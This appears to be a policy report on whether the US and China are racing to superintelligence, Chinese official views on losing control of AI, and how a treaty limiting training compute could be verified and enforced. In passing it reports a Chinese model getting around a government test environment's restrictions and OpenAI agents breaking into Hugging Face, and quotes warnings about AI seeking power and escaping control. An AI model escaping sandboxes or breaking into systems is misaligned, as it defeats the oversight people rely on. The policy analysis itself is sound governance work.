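Officials may also know things that outsiders don't. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex on sensitive security issues, including how to counter rivals' dangerous uses of AI. The public doesn't know whether American intelligence agencies believe China has a secret AGI project, how likely they think a loss of control is, or whether the United States has plans to sabotage a Chinese project. It also can't rule out a secret American AGI project. A president who was willing to accept limits might hide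 that to get better terms from Xi.

Secret evidence could strengthen or undermine the case for racing. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt this, but he kept them secret, and fear of a missile gap kept shaping American policy after he left office.

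## Whether China is racing and has the same interest in restraint

American intelligence agencies may know whether China is racing to superintelligence. Everyone else has to judge from what Chinese officials write, what Chinese companies build and where the money goes. Whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI is a separate question, because a government could both race and fear losing control, or do neither.

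### The race as an American story

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a US-China race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, think some of these actors believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the Chinese threat. They see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They add that even the US government has been inconsistent, because it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

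Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best AI models for anyone to download. The commentator Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, lists three leading models released this way this summer, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. A government that expected AI to decide who dominates the world would have good reason to stop these releases. But they also suit a country that is behind, since they win customers cheaply and reveal little to a rival with better models. The releases might stop if a Chinese company took the lead.

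China's official plans mostly concern putting AI to use. In August 2025 its cabinet launched an "AI+" programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state planning agency is still adding plans to it for important industries, according to the Securities Times (2026). Some Chinese scholars also judge AI by its practical results. When Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", the scholar Jiang Yuhao treated the order as a rebranding rather than the start of a race. Jiang said a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

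In *Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that the comparison with the Cold War oversimplifies world politics and ignores every country except the two largest. They still accept that the United States and China are competing in AI.

China could still be racing to AGI even though its policy documents emphasize adoption. Wide use of AI brings in the money and engineers that a race would need. American policy documents also emphasize adoption, while American companies pursue superintelligence.

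### What Chinese companies are aiming for

The clearest Chinese statement of that ambition came from Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and runs China's largest cloud business. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards the goal of superintelligence, which AI would reach by learning to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Wu was also advertising, since Alibaba rents out computers and gains if customers expect to need many more of them, but the company is really spending the money.

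DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as his company's goal since 2023, and other Chinese companies now talk about AI that builds AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced AGI is coming but not that something far beyond it will follow. If so, they may start recursive self-improvement, the process that most worries critics of racing, without expecting it to go very far.

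The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* that the heads of Chinese AI companies have published nothing like their American counterparts' long essays on catastrophe. The Chinese executives may not be worried, or they may think it unwise to say publicly that the industry their country favours most could kill everyone.

The Chinese state funds AI and, above all, the chip industry. In 2024 it set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 it set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. China trails so far in computing power that it could not race without its own chips. But it also needs them for phones, cars and missiles, and American export controls would be reason enough to make them even if it were not racing.

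Chinese officials do see a contest. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, in April 2026 listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, along with terrorism and separatism. He was also struck by how widely the armed forces had used AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Zhou writes that the main powers all regard AI as high ground to seize. These statements are about technological and military strength, which is a different goal from reaching superintelligence first. Washington can still reasonably worry about a rival that seeks such strength, and *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat".

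Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a government as racing if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first. There is no good public evidence that this is the Chinese government's main aim. If a country counts as racing because its companies want superintelligence, then both China and the United States are racing. Judging one country by its companies and the other by its policy papers makes it easy to reach whichever answer one wants.

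### What officials write about losing control

Chinese regulators described loss of control well before this year's incidents. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervised a safety framework which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, links this language to Xi Jinping, who said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

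Chinese guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from misbehaviour, and to leave final decisions to users. China also has evidence of such misbehaviour in one of its own models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said China would speed up AI legislation and write safety standards for every stage of a model's life. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that Wang also promised transition periods to ease compliance and "sandboxes" where companies can experiment under looser rules. China would continue to encourage open development. Wang called AI safety a problem that no single company or country could solve,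 and mentioned that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international incident (Sina Finance, 2026). The model was probably GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The national AI law has been slow to arrive. It first appeared in the cabinet's legislative plan in 2023. At a briefing in July 2026, the planning agency promised to speed it up, and its spokesman also praised Chinese companies for models with a trillion parameters, according to IT Home (2026). Caixin noted that there was still no such law as of November. The agency is responsible for economic growth, so its officials have good reason to want a law that companies can accept.

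### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

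This point takes up one sentence of Qing Yuan's long essay, at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan advises leaving industry room to experiment, drawing red lines that nobody may cross, and building trust by cooperating first on uncontroversial things such as climate warnings and disaster relief, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan blames export controls and exclusive clubs for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment, and blames "individual countries" for those measures.

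According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. That reading doesn't seem to fit here, because Qing Yuan writes of AI developing its own goals during the burst, and the regulator's 2025 framework had already described much the same sequence.

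The doubts about the essay's authority are more substantial. It gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, whereas the journal's April article on threats carried the name of a serving minister. Xi's July speech, which the essay quotes at length, was milder. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he asked for laws, monitoring and emergency response to AI's risks, and did not mention extinction. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November, so the editors evidently stand by it, but this adds little to its authority. The essay is good evidence that party theorists are now allowed to discuss human extinction from AI in public, but weak evidence that Xi expects it.

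In *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, an earlier commentary on the same website, the official writer Zhong Yan (2026) takes the danger seriously but draws the opposite conclusion from Western campaigners. Zhong recounts the Hugging Face break-in and attributes it to American neglect of safety, explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control completely. Zhong writes that the answer is certainly not to refuse to develop AI, but to govern it faster.

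That attitude could be a serious obstacle. Chinese leaders who think AI escapes because Americans are careless can believe in the danger and still feel safe building the technology themselves. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, imagines Xi telling Trump that if Trump is worried about his own AI, he should do something about it. American appeals for restraint also come alongside American chip controls, and the state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War" tactic.

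### How each reading changes the choice

Suppose the United States considers Chinese domination and losing control of AGI equally disastrous, and thinks that a Chinese project with no competitor would certainly end in one or the other. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that China would race even if the United States held back, so holding back carries a 10% risk of disaster. If the United States races alone, the risk is 5%. If both race, the risk is 40%, because the United States might lose and both would be careless.

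If nothing the United States did could affect China, racing would carry a risk of 8.5%, slightly lower than holding back. But if an American race raised the chance of a Chinese one from 10% to 60%, the risk from racing would be 26%. Racing becomes the worse choice once it raises the chance of a Chinese race above about 14%, so it matters a great deal whether China is already racing.

If China is certain to race, the same figures favour racing (40%) over holding back (100%). An agreement might still be better than either, but holding back alone would be reckless.

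The sort of agreement that is possible then depends on what China believes about the risk of losing control of AI. A Chinese government that was racing out of fear and dreaded losing control would be the partner that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. One that discounted the danger would see an agreement mainly as a way to stop the Americans. The economist Noah Smith worries about this second case and wants Americans to make China "properly scared" of AI (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

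China may have a selfish reason for restraint even without that fear. It has much less computing power and would probably be the underdog in a race. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, China should prefer that nobody build it. A mere pause might not appeal to China, as with the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, but a promise to forgo superintelligence would end the race. China would be much less willing to accept a limit on AI in general, because that would delay the growth its leaders want from AI. The leaders' domestic interests are less clear, since AI could either secure the party's rule or threaten it.

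### What would tell the readings apart

Zhipu's plan for a self-training model offers a fairly direct test of whether Chinese officials believe what *Qiushi* printed about an intelligence explosion. If they do, they should want to inspect such a model closely, and perhaps stop it. If they congratulate the company, the warning probably has little influence on policy. The AI law could offer similar evidence. A power to halt training would require China to give something up, so it would be stronger evidence that China takes the risk seriously than another sentence about human control.

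Signs of a race would include the state pooling chips from several companies, moving leading researchers into a closed project, or ending the release of weights and papers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. That might be a first step towards secrecy, but it might equally be a precaution against hackers or a response to American export controls.

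It is also hard to tell whether China does not want to race or is unable to. The difference would show once China had more chips. A government interested mainly in applications would use them to run AI for factories, hospitals and shops, while one pursuing superintelligence would put far more of them into training and AI research. Outsiders can see some of this in the models companies release and the data centres they build, but they cannot see how a company divides its computers between customers and experiments.

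A secret project could escape all these tests, as the Soviet biological weapons programme went unnoticed for years. But an AI project on the scale of the American ones would need chips that China is short of, and taking them from Alibaba or DeepSeek would slow those companies in ways their customers would notice.

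## How each side could check and enforce mutual restraint

If the United States and China both promised not to build superintelligence, each would want to know that the other was keeping its word. Their agreement would have to define what it prohibited, make large projects visible, expose cheating early enough for the other side to respond, and leave a cheater no better off.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined how well states could check on each other. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train a large model across many small data centres, algorithms would improve quickly, spies and soldiers would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work. They concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after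 about five years of serious effort. Rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be very hard to check.

### Where to draw the line

A ban that covered only superintelligence would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a half-trained model will become. Inspectors can more easily measure compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI and how much calculation they do.

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit MIRI. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum.

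States would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s running day and night at half their top speed would take about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could break the limit quickly with the computers that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They want to stop before AGI can automate AI research, not just before superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. But they warned that once models could do much of this research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. The draft dates from November 2025, and AI already speeds up AI research, so a treaty signed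 today might already need those controls.

### What each check can show

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many advanced chips exist and who bought them | Smuggled chips, and old ones that have changed hands |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how much compute they hold | What the computers are doing, and small sites |
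| Inspections | Which chips a building contains, how they are connected and what they are running | Buildings that nobody has declared |
| Devices on or beside chips | Where a chip is, or what kind of work it is doing | Chips whose owners have disabled the device |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Small groups whose members stay silent |
| Spying | Almost anything, with luck | Almost anything, without it |

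Counting chips is the most promising place to start. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends compute as a point of control partly because advanced AI requires it. Chips are also physical objects, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A few inspectors at the factories could therefore track most new chips.

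Both sides could regulate AI chips without regulating ordinary computers. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the AI Futures Project's scenarios, points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop can't contain one. Hundreds of weaker chips wired together are a poor substitute.

Finding the chips that companies have already bought is harder. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips by searching for large data centres and following sales records. If a country had 10 million advanced chips, 150,000 would still be missing, almost twice the estimated capacity,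 in H100s, of China's Horinger data centre.

People may reveal what isn't in the records. A defector, not an inspector, exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. MIRI's draft gives whistleblowers protected channels and lets either country demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. MIRI also expects both governments to keep using their own spies.

### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

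Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. If they could read everything in a data centre, they might see training methods worth billions of dollars, customers' private messages and evidence of how the armed forces use AI. A state that reveals enough to prove it is keeping an agreement may therefore also reveal enough to endanger itself. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

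Engineers are working on checks that reveal less. One would limit how fast each rack of chips can send and receive data. Racks have to exchange enormous updates while training a model, but a rack that answers customers' questions mostly sends and receives text. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take more than a day to send, and ordinary training needs a new update every few seconds or minutes. Some training methods exchange updates much less often, so the limit would slow a cheater down but might not stop one.

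Another method is to record everything that enters and leaves a rack, then rerun a random sample of the work to check that the results match. If inspectors rerun one job in 1,000, a cheater who falsifies 3,000 jobs has a 5% chance of going undetected. But the inspectors need a computer they can trust to rerun the jobs, and the inspected country needs to know that the computer won't leak its secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that both countries examine and approve a special data centre, which would rerun the jobs privately and report only whether the work had followed the rules.

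Devices built into the chips could reduce the number of inspection visits, for example by reporting each chip's location. Scher and colleagues consider this technology immature and want inspectors to have physical access at first. An owner might refuse to install the software the device needs, or might make a chip appear to be in another city.

None of these methods fully solves the problem of AI doing AI research. They may show that a data centre is running an approved model rather than training a new one. But a model designing its successor receives questions and sends back answers, much like one helping a customer write software. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to know something about the content of these exchanges, which the privacy measures are supposed to hide.

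The cost of verification looks manageable. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and the checks would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take a year or two to prepare, while Harack and colleagues assume five years. Either way, governments would have to start before they had a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

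### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman base their optimism about inspections on a theory that Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, published in 2023. If a technology's military uses resemble its civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. If the economy and the armed forces use it everywhere, closer inspection exposes more secrets.

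AI in general does badly on both counts. But Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would do well, because it would need the largest data centres, and because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so no economy depends on it. A state could also keep its military AI in other buildings, so that inspecting the project would not expose it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to distinguish from other AI work.

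Vaynman and Volpe apply the same theory to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and are much more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors can't verify an agreement without learning too much. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examines an advanced AI model might learn about its algorithms, its training data, and the companies and military units that use it.

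Today's data centres mostly support Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The largest ones belong to companies that train new models and sell access to existing ones, so a huge data centre is no longer a sign of an unusual project. The companies also use the models they sell to help build the next ones, and superintelligence could emerge from this ordinary business without anyone starting a separate project. Inspectors can still use size to decide which buildings to visit, which is very useful, but not to predict what they will find there.

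An agreement could make projects easier to distinguish, for instance by requiring companies to train models and serve customers in separate buildings. Vaynman and Volpe mention a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union once deployed space rockets and nuclear missiles in the same way, but by the 1970s they kept the missiles in hardened underground silos and the space rockets on open launch pads. The two governments had made these choices for their own reasons, but as a result anyone could tell the rockets and missiles apart.

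Vaynman and Volpe would apply this approach to weapons through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would have to mark their military AI, run it on separate hardware, or build it so that people could follow its reasoning. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same standards to buy its military technology. The cartel would not stop anyone from building AGI, but it could make a stronger agreement easier to verify, because a government would have less to lose by letting inspectors into its commercial data centres if its military AI ran on separate machines.

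The two sides also disagree about what a state would gain and risk by reaching AGI first. Vaynman and Volpe assume the first state won't gain a large or lasting advantage, so states have less reason to expose their secrets to stop a rival from getting there first. They think a decisive advantage would make cheating too tempting for any agreement to work. Katzke and Futerman assume the advantage would be decisive but expect the dangers of superintelligence to deter cheating, so they think states would accept some leaks in exchange for restraint. Imperfect inspections may be enough if it is as dangerous as they believe for one state to build superintelligence on its own, but even good inspections may not be enough if it is fairly safe.

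The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects that counting and capping works for weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over compute, factories and talent. This is a good argument against counting AI systems, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, which counts chips.

### How soon cheating must come to light

Inspectors can take some time to catch a cheater, as long as they do so before it gains a significant advantage. METR reported in November that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found a similar pace early in 2026. At that rate, if a cheater's models could do a week's work when the agreement began, they could do 1.8 weeks' work after three months of undetected development, 3.2 weeks' work after six months, and ten weeks' work after a year.

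This is an upper bound for a hidden project, which would have far fewer chips than the companies behind the trend and could not openly hire researchers or buy equipment. If it advanced at a tenth of the normal pace, a year of cheating would lengthen the tasks by only about 26%. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the project's own *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain.

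The faster a hidden project could move, the better the checks must be. Suppose the checks have a one-in-five chance of exposing a hidden project in any three-month period. They would then have a 59% chance of exposing it within a year and an 83% chance within two years, and would almost certainly expose it within a decade. That would be excellent if the project needed ten years to succeed, but poor if it needed only one.

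A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its data centres. This would give it far more compute than a hidden project, and it might advance at roughly the full rate. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. If states instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Others would have much more time to respond, but people would give up far more of those benefits.

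### Why the limits would have to tighten

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a training run that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and the draft treaty would not require monitoring for a run that small. The limit on unmonitored hardware would weaken sooner, because after three years one H100 could do more than 16 can today.

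Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another discovery like it.

The states could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues want to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training, better AI chips and training across scattered sites. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so investigators could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new one would be evidence of banned research. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons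 secret from the moment anyone produced it.

A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce than nuclear secrecy, because researchers can test many ideas on small computers and much of the necessary knowledge is already public. It would also give governments power over what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues dislike this, but they see no other way to make a long halt work.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires developers to publish their research. Outsiders could then spot dangerous methods, and a company would gain less from a secret discovery. But researchers on a hidden project could read the papers too. The plan is therefore designed to get most of its progress from adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily do. Alexander also wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two, before dangerous AI can be trained on a university's computers.

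### Making cheating unprofitable

Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the dangers of a race would not want to restart one. That may be true if both governments fear losing control of AGI, but a government that puts the chance of losing control at 1% would need a stronger reason not to cheat.

Under the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state suspected of a violation would have five days to answer questions. A council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other members could use cyberattacks or military force against the facility involved. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to decide unanimously, so neither could be found guilty without its own vote. In practice, each would be deterred mainly by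 what the other might do alone, as it would be without a treaty, though inspections would give both better evidence.

Plan A aims to stop a state that breaks the deal from using the computers it built while the deal was in force. Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement collapsed after several years, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He suggests giving each country a switch that can disable the other's newer data centres, or building those data centres where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Either method would punish a violation quickly and with fairly little bloodshed. But once an economy depended on those data centres, the rival could also threaten them during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, and hackers would try to get control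 of the switches.

Someone would still have to interpret the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* asks who would decide whether missing compute was an accounting error or part of a secret project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how the two countries would see each other's computers but lacks procedures for making decisions. A false accusation could end the agreement, and a long argument could give a country that really was cheating the time it needed.

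The two governments would also have to control their own companies. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies often accept restrictions when staying out would cost them more. American chemical companies, for instance, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of markets. AI companies might accept safety standards for similar reasons, but they would be much less willing to accept a ban on AGI, which many of them exist to build. Governments would need to pass laws and probably compensate the companies.

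Other countries matter less at first, because few of them can build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using export controls and sanctions against those that refuse to join. Plan A offers other countries data centres and a share of the wealth from AI.

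### Three proposals and how they would end

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a much more modest proposal in a 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin. During that month it would hold a convention to draft treaties on AI and the problems it might cause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

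| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states forgo | Superintelligence, and AGI that could automate AI research | Rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence until about 2040 | Frontier AI development for a month |
| Where the line falls | A limit on training compute, plus a ban on some research | A ceiling on capability that both countries raise together | An expert panel's judgement, guided by benchmarks |
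| Who is in charge | The United States and China, unanimously | Each country regulates its own companies, and the other audits them | Mainly the United States |
| Penalty for cheating | Sanctions, then force | Loss of newer data centres | Exclusion from the convention |
| When it ends | When experts agree that superintelligence can be built safely | When alignment is solved, ideally by 2040 | After a month, unless extended |

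MacAskill's pause would be the easiest to accept, because a country with a lead of several months would give up little. It would also come when the danger was clearer and better AI could help with the negotiations. But a month would be long enough only to draft rules, not to make superintelligence safe, and the United States might ignore the rules once it was far ahead. The panel would also find it hard to time the pause. With AI already speeding up AI research, some experts might say that the intelligence explosion had begun, while others might want stronger evidence. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and doesn't currently plan to develop it.

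MIRI's draft treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions only after alignment researchers have a record of several years' success and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Members would review the treaty every three years. A state could leave with a year's notice. The others could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, though a state determined to build it might not cooperate.

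Plan A would allow much faster progress. AI would reach the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries would then pause while huge numbers of these systems worked on alignment under close guard. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and he isn't sure a decade will be long enough.

If alignment takes longer than that, the pause can continue, but the agreement may weaken. Alexander points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. Hidden projects would also have had more time, and better algorithms would have made them harder to find. The two governments might then have to choose between relying on checks they no longer trusted and building a superintelligence they didn't yet know how to control.

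## How the two governments could reach an agreement, and what they have agreed so far

Inspections could help the United States and China keep an agreement, but the two governments would first have to settle its terms. Both might prefer some agreement to a race and still reject every version the other would sign. The United States wants to preserve its lead, China doesn't want to be permanently second, and each suspects the other would use a slowdown to gain an advantage.

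### Why a shared interest is not enough

Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of losing control of the first superintelligence, and a supervised slowdown would cut that to 5%. Each state values controlling the superintelligence at 1, and values control by its rival or by no one at 0. The United States expects a 70% chance of winning a race, so racing is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, to it. It will accept a slowdown only if the terms leave it at least a 59% chance of finishing first, because 0.59 × 0.95 is about 0.56.

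If China agrees that it has only a 30% chance of winning, it will accept any slowdown that leaves it at least a 25% chance, so many deals are possible. But if China thinks its new chip factories give it a 50% chance, racing is worth 0.4 to it, and it will want at least a 42% chance under a slowdown. The two countries' demands then add up to 101%, so no deal is possible, even though a slowdown would make both safer.

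An agreement not to build superintelligence at all avoids this problem because there is no first place to divide. If each state valued a world without superintelligence at 0.6, both would prefer it to racing. But the United States would gain only 0.04, and a small doubt about China's honesty could cancel that gain.

The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. That is true of keeping a deal that both sides can check, but self-interest doesn't determine the terms, on which the two governments' interests conflict.

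### Promising to slow down, or slowing down first

Either government could begin with a conditional commitment. For example, Congress could pass a limit on training runs that took effect only when China adopted the same limit and let inspectors confirm it. If China refused, American companies would lose nothing. But a government can set conditions that it knows its rival will reject, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1970 talks on missiles with multiple warheads.

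Slowing down first would be more convincing. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that the United States might start with rules for its own companies and then try to extend them abroad. They define pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed, and argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less to steal.

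In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that how much a US slowdown would slow China matters more than how far behind China is now. They distinguish the progress Chinese companies make with their own chips, researchers and data from the progress that depends on the United States, through means such as smuggled chips, distillation or espionage. Suppose China is eight months behind and the United States halves its pace. If China kept going at full speed, it would catch up in 16 months. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, China would slow by a quarter and need 32 months.

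Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States can safely slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the country with more chips could quickly speed up again. He considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have less than twice as much compute as a single Chinese project.

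An American slowdown would also give China a concession that Washington might have hoped to trade, and get nothing in return. But Beijing would find it hard to dismiss the slowdown as a trick to hold China back, which is how *Global Times* described Anthropic's appeal for restraint.

### Small steps and shared benefits

*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that governments that won't slow down can still cooperate on a narrower goal, containing cyberattacks by AI agents. Both countries want to contain these attacks before the damage spreads through other countries and shared software. The United States could work with China on this without trusting China or giving it the best American models.

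Zhang and Du also point out a weakness in any system for reporting accidents. A company that reports a failure makes others safer, but it bears the burden of reporting and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. Governments would face a worse version of this problem. If a secret AGI project nearly escaped control, warning the other side would also reveal that the project exists.

Rendall and colleagues recommend joint safety research, which requires more openness and could help the two countries' scientists agree on how dangerous AI is.

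The United States could instead offer China a share of the benefits. Chips are an obvious offer, but China has shown little interest in buying them. Brookings (2026) reported in June that US regulators had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities had not let their AI companies buy them. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China may buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry. If China wants to avoid depending on American chips, it won't give up much to get more of them.

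A promise to share the wealth from superintelligence would be hard to believe, because it would have to be kept only after one country had a decisive advantage, when nobody could force that country to keep it. Benefits that arrive early, such as lower tariffs, would be more credible.

### Goldstein and Salib's case for pressure

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, October 2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They think China needs a stronger reason to agree, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both countries.

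The clearest target for such a threat is compute, because Chinese companies still rent a lot of it abroad. If China agreed to pace its development, it would keep that compute and face a less reckless American competitor. The United States could then slow down without losing its lead. In the earlier example, a credible threat that cut China's chance of winning a race from 50% to 30% would lower the share it insisted on from 42% to 25%, making a deal possible again.

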